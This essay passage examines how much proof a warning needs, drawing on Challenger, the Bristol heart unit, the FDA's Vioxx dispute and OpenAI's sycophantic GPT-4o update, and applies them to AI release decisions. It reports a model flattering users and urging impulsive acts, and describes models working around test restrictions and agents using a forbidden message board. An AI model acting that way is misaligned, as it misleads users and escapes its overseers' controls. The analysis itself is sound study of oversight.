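The formula needs a value for p, and sometimes nobody can supply one. In *Science and Trans-Science*, the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg (1972) called such questions trans-scientific, defining them as those "which can be asked of science and yet which cannot be answered by science". One of his examples was whether a very low dose of radiation, close to the limit then permitted for the public, raises the mutation rate in mice by half a percent. Testing this directly with 95 percent confidence would require about eight billion mice.

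Weinberg's other main example was a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers can estimate the chance of one, perhaps one in ten million per year, by listing the ways a reactor might fail and combining the known failure rates of its parts. But they can't prove that the list is complete, and to check the figure directly they would have to run about 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Physicists could say with certainty what would happen if every safety rod in a certain type of reactor failed as its turbine tripped, but qualified experts disagreed about whether all the rods would ever fail together.

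Estimates for AI have similar gaps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts and finds no agreed method for estimating the risk of AI catastrophes. Capability tests show what a model can do, but not how likely somebody is to cause harm with it or how bad that harm would be. Analysts can break an attack into steps and ask experts for the chance of each, but the experts struggle without past cases. Most current risk models also treat the steps as independent, which is rarely justified. For instance, attackers skilled enough to use an AI model well may also be better at choosing weak targets, in which case multiplying the two chances as if they were unrelated would make p too low.

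In the worked example, suppose the testers can say only that p lies between 0.1 and 1 percent. With r back at 0.4, the benefit of waiting ranges from 0.4 to 4. At the bottom of that range both executives should release the model, and at the top both should wait. The decision now depends on whether they plan for the middle of the range or the worst case, and the test results can't determine which they should choose.

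Harvey Brooks, replying to Weinberg in a letter also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, wanted to separate questions that science can never answer from those it can't answer yet. Slowing down may help with the second kind. Two months might be enough to learn whether a new filter works, but not to learn how often criminals will attempt an attack that nobody has tried before.

Weinberg thought scientists had a special duty in these debates to explain where science ends, though he noticed that experts defending a position found this hard. For a lab's testers, that duty would mean reporting "we can't estimate this" as a finding, without presenting it as a high estimate. Executives should not read it as a low one.

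### Values inside the tests

Even where testers can produce a number, their choices affect it. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) extended Rudner's argument from the final conclusion to the earlier stages of research, including how scientists classify their data. Her main example is a 1978 Dow Chemical study of rats exposed to dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver on three occasions over the following years and counted different numbers of tumours. The paper industry requested the third review, in which seven pathologists voted on how to classify the slides they disagreed about.

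A pathologist who calls every borderline slide healthy makes dioxin look safer and leads to looser regulation, while calling them all cancerous has the opposite effect. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally prevent bias, but the higher doses had visibly damaged the liver, so the pathologists could tell which rats had received them.

AI testers face borderline cases too. A model might find a software flaw and write an attack that fails because of one typo. If the tester counts this as a failure, p goes down. Kaur points out that a stricter scoring rule can raise the measured rate of harm even if the model hasn't changed. Anthropic made a similar choice when its staff survey grouped every probability below 50 percent into one answer.

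Values could easily become an excuse for ignoring evidence, so Douglas limits the role they may play. Elliott's *Direct and Indirect Roles for Values in Science* (2011) examines this theme of her 2009 book. On her account, values may help to decide how much evidence a claim needs, but they may not take the place of evidence. An executive may judge a 1 percent risk acceptable, but may not treat the importance of the launch as evidence that the risk is below 1 percent.

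A lab could try to leave these judgments to policy specialists instead of testers. Douglas considers a similar arrangement for science in general and thinks it would work badly. The overseers would have to follow the research at every stage and have the power to change it, which scientists would probably resent. The overseers would also miss dangers that only the scientists could foresee. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos realised that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, a danger few people elsewhere could have thought of. Hans Bethe calculated that the chance was vanishingly small.

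This is a good reason to involve researchers in judgments about harm, but it doesn't show that they should make the final decision. Bethe was the right person to calculate the chance that the test would ignite the atmosphere, but everyone at risk should have had a say in how small that chance had to be before the test went ahead.

### Who bears the loss

In the worked example, both executives put L at 1,000, but most of that loss would fall on people outside the lab, such as patients whose hospital loses its computers. Weinberg believed such people had a right to take part in the debate even if they lacked scientific training. He cited the saying that "he whose shoe pinches can tell something to the shoemaker". He also thought public argument had helped make American reactors safer than Soviet ones, some of which had no containment shell.

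People also disagree enormously about the size of L. Someone who values future generations highly may put the loss from human extinction many times higher than someone who counts only people alive today. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how to argue that an AI system is safe, notes that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would make the severity appear infinite. If L is infinite, the formula favours delay whenever p and r are above zero, however large the drawbacks of delay. But the formula stops being useful if delay also carries some chance of extinction, for example by letting a careless rival take the lead, because both sides are then infinite.

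For smaller disasters, a legislature could make the value judgment openly and in advance by declaring, for example, that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than delaying a safe one. Testers could then use Kaur's method to work out how much evidence a lab needs. That would work for fairly common failures. But for a harmful response that occurs once in 10,000 prompts, the same standard requires 92,097 clean results, and the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has only 2,100 questions.

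*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds no authoritative, universally accepted set of thresholds for severe AI risk, although governments made creating one a goal at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Labs therefore set their own thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) includes making labs' criteria for acceptable risk comparable among the field's unsolved problems.

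## Must a warning come with proof?

Until labs follow agreed thresholds, people in a meeting will often have to decide how much evidence a warning needs. When the evidence is inconclusive, the side that bears the burden of proof loses. OpenAI restricted Astra because it could not rule out a Critical capability, which put the burden on those who wanted to proceed.

In disputes over a space shuttle, a children's heart unit and a chatbot, specialists close to the work warned that something was wrong but could not prove it. Each time, managers put the burden of proof on those who wanted to stop.

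### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Morton Thiokol built the boosters in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup. At ignition the joint opened slightly, and the rings had to spread into the gap within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber is stiffer and spreads more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

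In January 1985, after exceptionally cold weather in Florida, a shuttle had flown with its O-rings at a calculated 53°F (12°C). Gas had blown past the first ring in two joints and burned the grease behind it jet black. The forecast for Challenger's launch was below freezing, at 26 to 29°F.

On the evening of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah held a teleconference with NASA staff in Alabama and Florida. Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest on any earlier flight. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident took testimony from the main participants about what happened next.

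NASA's side questioned whether the cold was to blame, since gas had also leaked past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had leaked far more. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he had no data to do so, and knew only that the forecast was "away from goodness in the current data base". George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but added that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing ones. He said that with a limit of 53°F, NASA might have to wait until April.

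Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, walked up to the managers and sketched the joint again. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease. Neither felt anyone was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then decided without asking the other engineers to vote. Thiokol rejoined the call, described the data as inconclusive and recommended the launch.

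Lund told the commission that NASA had reversed the usual burden of proof. In earlier reviews Thiokol had to show that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He and his colleagues "couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". The new standard emerged, unannounced, from an important customer's questions, and Lund said he did not notice the change until days later.

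There was a written standard, but the two sides read it differently. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, understood that the booster was qualified only for 40 to 90°F, so the forecast alone ruled out a launch. Mulloy replied that the range referred to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine", because the huge mass of fuel would stay warm through hours of extreme cold while the joints froze. NASA staff told him they would pass on his concerns in an advisory capacity.

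NASA managers who considered the matter closed did not pass on the engineers' concerns about the O-rings to the officials with final authority over the Challenger launch. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that he would have waited for the temperature to reach 53°F if he had known. NASA therefore had officials with the power and willingness to stop the launch.

### What the engineers could have shown

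The best evidence against launching Challenger was a comparison of flights with and without O-ring damage, which nobody had made. The evening before the launch, the managers looked only at the flights with damage, which were scattered between 53 and 75°F with no obvious pattern. The Presidential Commission later added the undamaged flights.

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights with heat damage | Flights without |
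|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones. This figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the commission could choose its dividing line after seeing the results, but the pattern is hard to dismiss.

In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used data from 23 earlier launches to estimate the probability of a catastrophic joint failure. They put it at 13 percent or more at 31°F, the temperature when Challenger took off. Waiting for 60°F would have cut their minimum estimate to 2 percent. Both figures are uncertain, especially the first, because it extends a trend 22 degrees below the coldest previous flight.

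Even so, they show what was wrong with the standard that Lund described. If the risk was 13 percent, Challenger would have flown safely 87 times out of 100. So even a perfect analysis could not have proved that the booster would fail, which is the proof Lund thought he needed. Yet few people would knowingly accept a 13 percent chance of killing a crew to avoid a short delay.

Edward Tufte, an expert on displaying data visually, blamed the engineers in his 1997 book *Visual Explanations*. They sent NASA 13 charts, and none plotted damage against temperature for every flight. Tufte drew that graph himself and argued that nobody who saw it would have dared to launch. He described a "scandalous discrepancy" between the engineers' task and the images they made for it.

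Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Boisjoly, say that the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's graph because they had calculated O-ring temperatures for only two past flights. Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures and much other information in September 1985 but had received none of it. Robison and his colleagues also find two errors in the graph. It mixes air temperatures with ring temperatures, which differed by 11 degrees on the cold flight, and it combines all types of damage into one score, although the engineers mainly feared that a ring would fail to seal at all.

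Boisjoly had his own reputation to defend, but the missing data matter more than the errors in the graph. NASA asked the engineers to support their claim with data they had requested four months earlier and never received. An AI lab could put a tester in the same position by withholding a model's training records and then dismissing the tester's concern as speculation.

The engineers' other evidence was mixed. Thompson had squeezed an O-ring between two plates and moved the plates apart. At 100°F the ring kept contact, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. But boosters fired on the ground with their O-rings at 47 to 50°F had not leaked. The engineers were surer that the flight would be dangerous than they were of the reason. They suspected the cold, but they couldn't rule out the putty inside the joints or the pressure technicians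 used to test the seals.

### How damage became normal

The commission described managers who put the schedule ahead of their engineers' warnings. In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) explains how she began with the same view and abandoned it. She spent nearly ten years on the case, using more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and interviews with the people involved. In the second year she found that several supposed violations of NASA's rules had in fact followed them.

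In 1985, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters because of O-ring damage, and Mulloy waived it before each of the remaining flights. The commission took this to mean that he had disregarded a safety rule. Vaughan found that a constraint required an extra review, and that a waiver was a signed record that engineers had done the review and accepted the risk.

She concluded that managers and engineers had drifted into danger together. Nobody had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings, but on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, it burned away 0.053 inches of one. Tests later indicated that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing, so engineers judged smaller losses acceptable. Each safe return made that judgment look sounder. In April 1985 a ring in a different kind of joint lost 0.171 inches, far more than the predicted maximum. NASA attributed the damage to the way technicians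 had checked the seal for leaks, changed the check and continued flying.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept warning signs as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. In an interview for Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she explained that conduct that looks plainly wrong to outsiders can come to seem ordinary to an organisation's own staff. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, had compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette. Vaughan objects that roulette players know they are gambling, whereas NASA's staff believed their analyses had shown the flights were safe.

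She adds that NASA's structure hid the remaining doubts. At the lowest level of review, engineers argued all day over thick packages of charts. By the time the subject reached the top level, it took up two pages and ten minutes, and the ambiguous results were no longer included.

The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had also written the earlier assessments accepting O-ring damage. According to Vaughan, they shared their managers' belief that a serious objection needs numbers and that the hierarchy should decide. Boisjoly's testimony supports her claim about hierarchy. He told the commission that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer and then decide. No one spoke when a NASA manager asked at the end of the teleconference whether anyone disagreed.

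Robison and colleagues give the engineers more credit. In their account, the engineers believed that no shuttle should fly until someone found the cause of the leaks, but they lost that argument with NASA in August 1985 and could then only propose a temperature limit. Boisjoly also disliked Vaughan's explanation, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." Vaughan's account rests on more documents, but engineers who signed assessments after losing an argument may not have agreed with everything in them.

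Their disagreement affects who should hold authority. If the commission was right, giving the engineers a veto would have solved much of the problem. If Vaughan was right, a veto might have saved Challenger on 27 January but would not have prevented the years of drift, because the engineers had been approving the flights. (NASA lost another shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 after again growing used to a recurring fault.)

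AI testers could gradually come to accept violations in a similar way. Suppose a model works around a restriction during a test and does no damage, so staff add a filter and continue testing. The next model does it more often, again harmlessly, and staff treat that rate as the new baseline. OpenAI's decision in June 2026 to let an evaluation continue, although its agents were using a forbidden message board, would fit this pattern. But one decision can't establish the pattern, and Vaughan needed the records of 24 flights to do so.

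### Bristol's missing benchmark

Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist, joined the Bristol Royal Infirmary in September 1988 and was immediately concerned that heart operations took too long, keeping patients on the bypass machine longer. That year, according to the BRI Inquiry's *Final Report*, the unit performed 29 operations on children under one, and 11 of the children died. The year before, 7 had died after 25 operations.

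A death rate of 38 percent was alarming but proved little. With only 29 operations, the underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 23 to 56 percent, and the surgeons might have had unusually sick patients. More operations would have narrowed the range, but in a heart unit, waiting for more evidence means operating on more children at a hospital that may be dangerous.

In 1989 Bolsin took his worries to Cedric Prys-Roberts, the professor of anaesthesia, and the next year wrote to John Roylance, the hospital's top manager. Bolsin and a colleague, Andrew Black, then compiled the unit's results themselves. Their audit suggested that children were dying after several types of operation more often than elsewhere.

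The surgeons replied that the numbers were small, the patients were very ill, and results would improve as the team gained experience. They also disputed the audit's accuracy and resented that Bolsin had collected the figures without them. He was easier to dismiss because he was a recently appointed anaesthetist judging the work of surgeons. James Wisheart, the senior surgeon, was for a time also the hospital trust's medical director, so a complaint about the unit could end up with the man who ran it. Roylance, a doctor himself, thought clinicians should settle clinical matters.

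Nobody had set a death rate at which the Bristol unit had to stop, so Bolsin had to show that it fell below an unwritten standard. John Farndon, the professor of surgery, told the BRI Inquiry that he had informed the hospital's audit committee that the heart surgeons sent their results to an outside body, which he considered "a secure mechanism". But the national register that received such results did not publish them by hospital or order anyone to stop operating.

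In January 1995 the unit planned an arterial switch, an operation to correct two major arteries that are connected the wrong way round, on an 18-month-old child. Bolsin opposed it at a meeting the evening before, but his colleagues went ahead and the child died. Two outside specialists then reviewed the unit and confirmed that its results for the switch operation in newborns were poor. According to the BRI Inquiry, they also wrote that it was "not possible to determine the cause" and thought it would be shortsighted to blame only the surgeons' skill. If leading heart specialists could not explain the deaths, it was unreasonable to expect Bolsin, an anaesthetist, to do so before anyone acted.

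Six years later, the public inquiry's report, *Learning from Bristol* (BRI Inquiry, 2001), estimated that 30 to 35 more children under one had died at Bristol from 1991 to 1995 than would have been expected at a typical unit in England. The death rate for children under one after open-heart surgery was roughly double that of other centres. *Quality of surgery was not the only problem at Bristol* (Dyer, 1999) had reported an earlier estimate from the inquiry's hearings of at least 34 avoidable deaths between 1988 and 1995, the most at any of 12 centres.

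The surgeons' explanation was partly true, since hospitals that perform few such operations do tend to have worse results. But Bolsin's *Mortality and volume of cases in paediatric cardiac surgery* cites a later statistical analysis in which the low number of operations accounted for only 12 to 17 percent of Bristol's excess deaths. Bolsin is not a neutral source, but the analysis was not his. After a new surgeon took over in 1995, the unit's death rate fell below the national average, which also makes it unlikely that sicker patients had been the main cause.

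Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, whose research on aircraft carriers supports giving more authority to staff close to the danger, examined Bristol in *Hospitals as Cultures of Entrapment* (2003). They argued that the surgeons had committed themselves to a demanding programme publicly and by choice, and could not easily back out. People in that position look for reasons why they were right. The reasons at Bristol were plausible, and one of them, that the team was still learning, could explain almost any result, so even a death could be treated as an argument for more practice.

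An AI company that has publicly promised a product may become trapped in the same way. It can treat a failed safety test as a reason to stop or as a normal part of developing a difficult technology. Bolsin's audit lacked an agreed benchmark and a fair adjustment for how ill the children were. The hospital could have supplied both much more easily than he could.

### The update that felt "slightly off"

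In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI explained its decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. Together with other changes, these ratings seem to have weakened the training signal that had limited flattery.

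Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI also had experienced model designers talk to the model at length, which staff called a "vibe check", and some of the designers said the model felt "slightly off".

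OpenAI considered withholding the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", but decided to launch it. It now calls this "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) considered it the company's biggest mistake in the episode, and a commentary reposted by ISPR's *Perils of presence* remarked on OpenAI's decision to override its experts in favour of a larger group of ordinary users.

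The favourable user test was weaker evidence than it looked. A model that flatters people will do well on a test that measures whether people like it, so the fault improved the score. NASA's record of safe flights had a similar weakness, because a joint that fails occasionally will usually hold for several flights first. People who want to overrule a warning should first ask whether their own evidence would be any different if the warning were right.

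OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. The testers also had no score to point to, because OpenAI's formal launch review didn't include a sycophancy test, although the company had been discussing the risk for some time. *The New York Times* later reported, based on interviews with employees, that the team responsible for the model's tone had found the update too eager to validate users and had opened an internal discussion channel about sycophancy. This differs from OpenAI's account, but both could be accurate if that discussion never became part of the launch review.

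The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules. Previously, its tests for problems such as hallucination and deception had mostly tracked progress and had not directly blocked a release. The company promised to treat these problems, along with reliability and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It planned to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, to try models first with users who volunteer to give feedback.

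These rules lower the standard of proof that a worried tester has to meet, but they don't give the tester a veto. The postmortem does not specify who decides whether a feeling is strong enough to block a launch. Under the new rules, the person who overruled the testers in April could listen to them more carefully and still reach the same decision.

### If every unease stopped a launch

An obvious objection is that experts are uneasy about so many things that a lab might never release anything if one person's discomfort could cancel a launch. The newsletter Interconnects AI points out that odd models are common during development, and that testers can convince themselves that a model is good or bad. It estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before releasing the update.

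Suppose a lab prepares 100 updates, and 5 have a serious fault. Its testers raise alarms about 4 of the faulty updates and 19 of the 95 sound ones because they feel uneasy about them, so 19 of the 23 alarms are false. Cancelling every update that raised an alarm would waste the work on 19 sound updates. But if each alarm leads only to a week of further testing, which finds any fault, the lab loses 23 weeks and avoids 4 bad releases. If a bad release does as much harm as ten weeks of delay, the lab accepts 23 weeks of delay to avoid harm equivalent to 40.

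How much evidence a warning needs should depend on how drastic the requested action is, so an unproved warning can justify a short investigation even when it is probably wrong. In the first call on 27 January, several hours before the main teleconference, Thiokol's staff suggested delaying the launch until noon or the afternoon. By the main call, their recommendation had become a minimum temperature of 53°F, which Mulloy treated as a rule for all future launches. He had a point that data from two flights were weak support for a permanent rule that could ground the shuttle for much of the winter, but they were much stronger support for not launching the next morning.

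Bristol and OpenAI could each have acted on the warning they received without accepting that it was correct. Bristol could have sent babies who needed the riskiest operations to another hospital while outsiders checked Bolsin's figures, and OpenAI could have spent a few days testing whether the new model flattered people.

The evidence needed also depends on whether a decision can be reversed. A shuttle launch can't be undone, whereas OpenAI withdrew its update in about a day, so it could reasonably release a chatbot on weaker evidence of safety than NASA needed for a launch. But OpenAI could not take back what the model had already told people, and it acknowledged that such behaviour from a model raises concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. A few days of bad advice may do lasting harm to someone in a crisis.

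### Warnings that leave no record

Challenger, Bristol and GPT-4o are well known because the warnings were right and the people in charge ignored them. A warning that managers heed usually leads to a delay, whether it was right or wrong. If they ignore a mistaken warning, the launch goes well and everyone forgets the objection. Only a correct warning that managers ignore is likely to lead to a public inquiry, so these three cases cannot show how often unproved warnings turn out to be right.

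Vaughan found evidence of the forgotten cases at NASA. The agency delayed launches so often that the press mocked it. It had postponed Challenger's last flight three times and the shuttle flight before it seven times. The booster engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had once obtained a two-month delay. These delays suggest that NASA often listened to cautious engineers, which is easy to miss in the commission's account of a single night.

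Hindsight also affected the choice of witnesses. By Vaughan's count, 15 working engineers took part in the teleconference. The commission called the seven who had opposed the launch to testify in public and none of those who had favoured it. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room at Thiokol had spoken in favour of launching. That may be true, since some supporters of the launch may have stayed silent or been at NASA's sites. But readers of the commission's report could easily conclude that the engineers unanimously opposed the launch.

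The same problem makes OpenAI's episode hard to interpret. The company had updated GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness several times before, but it has not disclosed how often its testers had felt uneasy about those updates. OpenAI could learn very little from their unease in April if they had objected every time, but it should have learned a great deal if they had never objected before.

If a lab asked each tester, before every launch, to write down how worried they are and what they expect to go wrong, it would know after a few dozen releases whose unease tends to predict trouble. It would learn less from the models it held back, because a fault that never reaches the public is harder to confirm. The lab would have to keep testing those models after the decision, even though nobody would still be waiting for the results.

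## Do specialists in harm need power of their own? Evidence from medicine

A lab that knows whose concerns to trust must still decide what those people can do about them. They could advise an executive, as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does, or have the power to stop work themselves. American medicine has tried both arrangements. At the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), specialists who studied harm from approved drugs could only advise the colleagues who had approved those drugs. In Michigan's intensive care units, staff could stop a doctor who skipped a precaution against infection.

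### Two offices at the FDA

In the early 2000s, the FDA's Office of New Drugs decided whether a company could sell a drug. If the drug later seemed dangerous, the same office decided whether to change the label, restrict the drug or seek its withdrawal. A separate Office of Drug Safety studied the safety of drugs after approval. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Drug Safety* (2006) that the safety office served as a consultant and had no decision-making power.

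The Office of New Drugs was also much larger, with 715 staff in 2005 compared with 106 in the safety office. Fees from drug companies paid for more than half of the larger office's spending and came with deadlines for reviewing new drugs. Eight people had directed the safety office or its predecessors in ten years.

The physicians who made the decisions in the Office of New Drugs thought mainly about patients who needed treatment. They trusted clinical trials, in which researchers choose who gets a drug and who gets an alternative. The pharmacists and epidemiologists in the safety office worked from reports of side effects and the medical records of large populations. The Office of New Drugs also chose most of the questions they studied. It requested 71 percent of the roughly 600 safety reviews that the main surveillance division completed in 2004, and the division started only 7 percent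 itself.

### The dispute over Vioxx

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. Doctors hoped it would spare arthritis patients the ulcers and stomach bleeding that older painkillers can cause. The FDA's reviewer had noted a theoretical risk of heart attacks and written that only a larger set of data could settle whether the risk was real. Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist at the University of Washington, later told the Senate Finance Committee that only 752 patients had taken the usual doses for a year or more before approval.

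A serious danger could easily go unnoticed in a group that small. Suppose 5 in every 1,000 such patients normally have a heart attack each year and the drug doubles the rate. About eight of the 752 would have one, compared with about four in an equal group not taking the drug. Even if the drug had no effect, chance would split 12 heart attacks at least that unevenly 39 percent of the time. If millions of people took the drug, the same doubling would cause thousands of extra heart attacks a year.

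In 2000, Merck released the results of VIGOR, a trial that compared a high dose of Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Patients on Vioxx had five times as many heart attacks. Psaty calculated that treating 1,000 such patients with Vioxx for a year would prevent 24 stomach and bowel problems, about eight of them serious, and cause six extra heart attacks. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart, but its scientists had originally estimated that the lack of an aspirin-like effect would raise the risk by only a third.

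In April 2002, the FDA added the finding to the "Precautions" section of the Vioxx label, which is less prominent than the warnings. The agency still did not know whether the lower doses that most patients took were dangerous. Its safety office had tried to find out from reports of side effects, but concluded in 2001 that it could not tell from them whether Vioxx had caused the heart attacks, because many older people with arthritis have heart attacks anyway.

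David Graham, a senior scientist in the safety office, looked for the answer in the records of Kaiser Permanente, a large health insurer and hospital group. KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says* reports that the study covered 1.39 million patients, including 26,748 on Vioxx and 40,405 on its main competitor, Celebrex. After nearly three years, Graham's team found that the risk of heart attack or sudden cardiac death was 3.7 times as high on high-dose Vioxx as on Celebrex, and 1.5 times as high on low doses.

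In August 2004, Graham prepared to tell a conference that doctors should stop prescribing the high dose. According to *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004* (Graham, 2004), the director of the Office of New Drugs suggested changing this conclusion because the FDA was "not contemplating" a warning against that dose. Graham softened the wording because he feared the results would otherwise never appear. At a meeting on 22 September, a manager in his own office called the study "a scientific rumor". His superiors also complained, correctly, that he had not finished the full report, which he submitted on 30 September.

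Merck withdrew Vioxx that same day. Its APPROVe trial had compared a standard dose with a placebo in people with a history of benign bowel tumours, and those on Vioxx had twice the rate of heart attacks and strokes.

The director's suggestion had the order backwards. An agency may reasonably decide that the evidence is too weak for a warning, but the lack of a planned warning is no reason to think the drug is safer. Heather Douglas's rule would forbid that inference, because it lets values set the standard of evidence but not replace the evidence.

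### Different standards of evidence

Graham told the Senate committee in November 2004 that, based on his Kaiser study, Vioxx had caused nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths. Applying the risks from the VIGOR and APPROVe trials to everyone who had taken the drug gave a higher estimate of 88,000 to 139,000 people, of whom he thought 30 to 40 percent had probably died.

Sandra Kweder, a senior official in the Office of New Drugs, replied that these were the results of a mathematical model, not "real deaths". She pointed out that the same proportion of patients had died in both VIGOR groups, and that APPROVe was the first study to show a difference between Vioxx and a placebo. She had not expected the Kaiser study to be definitive. That study also put the risk of low-dose Vioxx close to that of naproxen and another older painkiller. She argued that Vioxx was the only drug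 of its type with a clear benefit for the stomach, which a specialist in harm might overlook.

Her office had good reason to distrust population studies. Such studies had once suggested that hormone replacement therapy protected women's hearts, but a large clinical trial found in 2002 that it might harm them. GAO explains that women who chose the treatment already tended to be healthier and better educated. Graham's team had data on 23 risk factors for heart attacks but not on obesity, so a similar hidden difference could have affected its results.

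Graham reasonably replied that trials often exclude the people most likely to suffer harm. He compared everyone who will take a drug to an envelope, and the people in its trials to the postage stamp. VIGOR had left out patients with recently diagnosed heart disease, but in one later study 42 percent of Vioxx users had a history of major cardiovascular disease. Colleagues at OpenAI had a similar disagreement over the study of heavy ChatGPT users, which some thought was too small and others took seriously. Studies of ordinary users are harder to interpret than controlled tests, but they are closer to the conditions in which harm occurs.

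Graham's main complaint was about the burden of proof. The FDA usually approves a drug only if statistical tests show with 95 percent confidence that it works, which protects patients from useless medicines. Graham said the agency used the same standard for harm, so it treated a drug as safe until someone was 95 percent certain that it wasn't. He compared this to saying that a gun with bullets in 90 of its 100 chambers isn't loaded.

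Graham's comparison overstates his case. The chance that a drug is dangerous depends partly on how plausible the danger was before the study, so a result at the 90 percent confidence level does not mean a 90 percent chance of danger. For Vioxx the danger was quite plausible, since Merck's scientists had discussed a possible link with heart attacks as early as 1996. Graham was right that the same standard of proof keeps a drug off the market when its benefit is in doubt but leaves it on the market when its harm is in doubt.

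### Would a veto have helped?

The obvious remedy was to give the safety office the power to withdraw drugs. Psaty proposed an independent centre for drug safety that might decide on withdrawals. Kweder said the FDA's system worked very well, but that she did not object to an independent office. Graham argued that staff who had approved a drug would resist evidence that they had been wrong.

But separating two offices protects specialists only from the other office, not from their own superiors. In the case of Vioxx, the safety office's own managers opposed Graham and doubted his study. If the office had held a veto in August 2004, those managers would have controlled it.

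Graham's record suggests that the FDA often followed his advice, but slowly. He testified that he had recommended withdrawing 12 drugs during his career and that only two were still on sale. The diabetes drug Rezulin, which caused liver failure, left the British market in December 1997 and the American market in March 2000. A more powerful safety office might have shortened that delay.

It might also have led to mistakes. At the hearing, Graham named five other drugs that he thought needed serious examination. The painkiller Bextra left the market the next year, and the weight-loss drug Meridia did in 2010, but Crestor, a cholesterol drug whose advantages he doubted, is still in wide use. Graham had asked only for further study of Crestor, but a specialist with the power to ban drugs and no duty to weigh their benefits might have banned it.

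### What the auditors found

GAO studied four drugs in detail and found that the two offices agreed most of the time. When they disagreed, they had no established criteria for deciding what to do. In March 2004, safety staff recommended the strongest type of warning for Bextra because its rate of serious skin reactions was 8 to 13 times that of similar drugs. The Office of New Drugs agreed about five months later, after asking for another analysis. The offices might have settled the matter sooner with a threshold set in advance.

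The Office of New Drugs could also decide who heard the safety staff. In 2002 the staff recommended withdrawing the arthritis drug Arava because of liver damage. The following March, the division responsible for Arava did not let them present their analysis to an outside advisory committee, saying the analysis lacked scientific merit. The division may have been right, since managers in the safety office also disagreed with the recommendation, but the committee had to judge the drug without hearing the staff's argument for withdrawing it.

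In February 2004, the FDA stopped another safety specialist from presenting an analysis that linked antidepressants to suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children. The Office of New Drugs considered the work preliminary and asked outside experts to reclassify the cases. The specialist had expected a delay of several months and had proposed discouraging the use of all but one antidepressant for depressed children in the meantime. That October, the FDA called for its strongest warning on antidepressants. The heads of the Office of New Drugs and of the FDA's drug centre later told GAO that keeping him from presenting had been a mistake.

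Staff in the FDA's drug safety office said their reports fell into a "black hole" because the Office of New Drugs sometimes never replied. The safety office could not tell GAO which actions its staff had recommended in 2004, because nobody was keeping track. Without a record, its managers could not show how often the Office of New Drugs had overruled them. Outsiders likewise cannot show how often OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has been overruled. The FDA had created new procedures for settling disputes, but by February 2006 nobody had used them.

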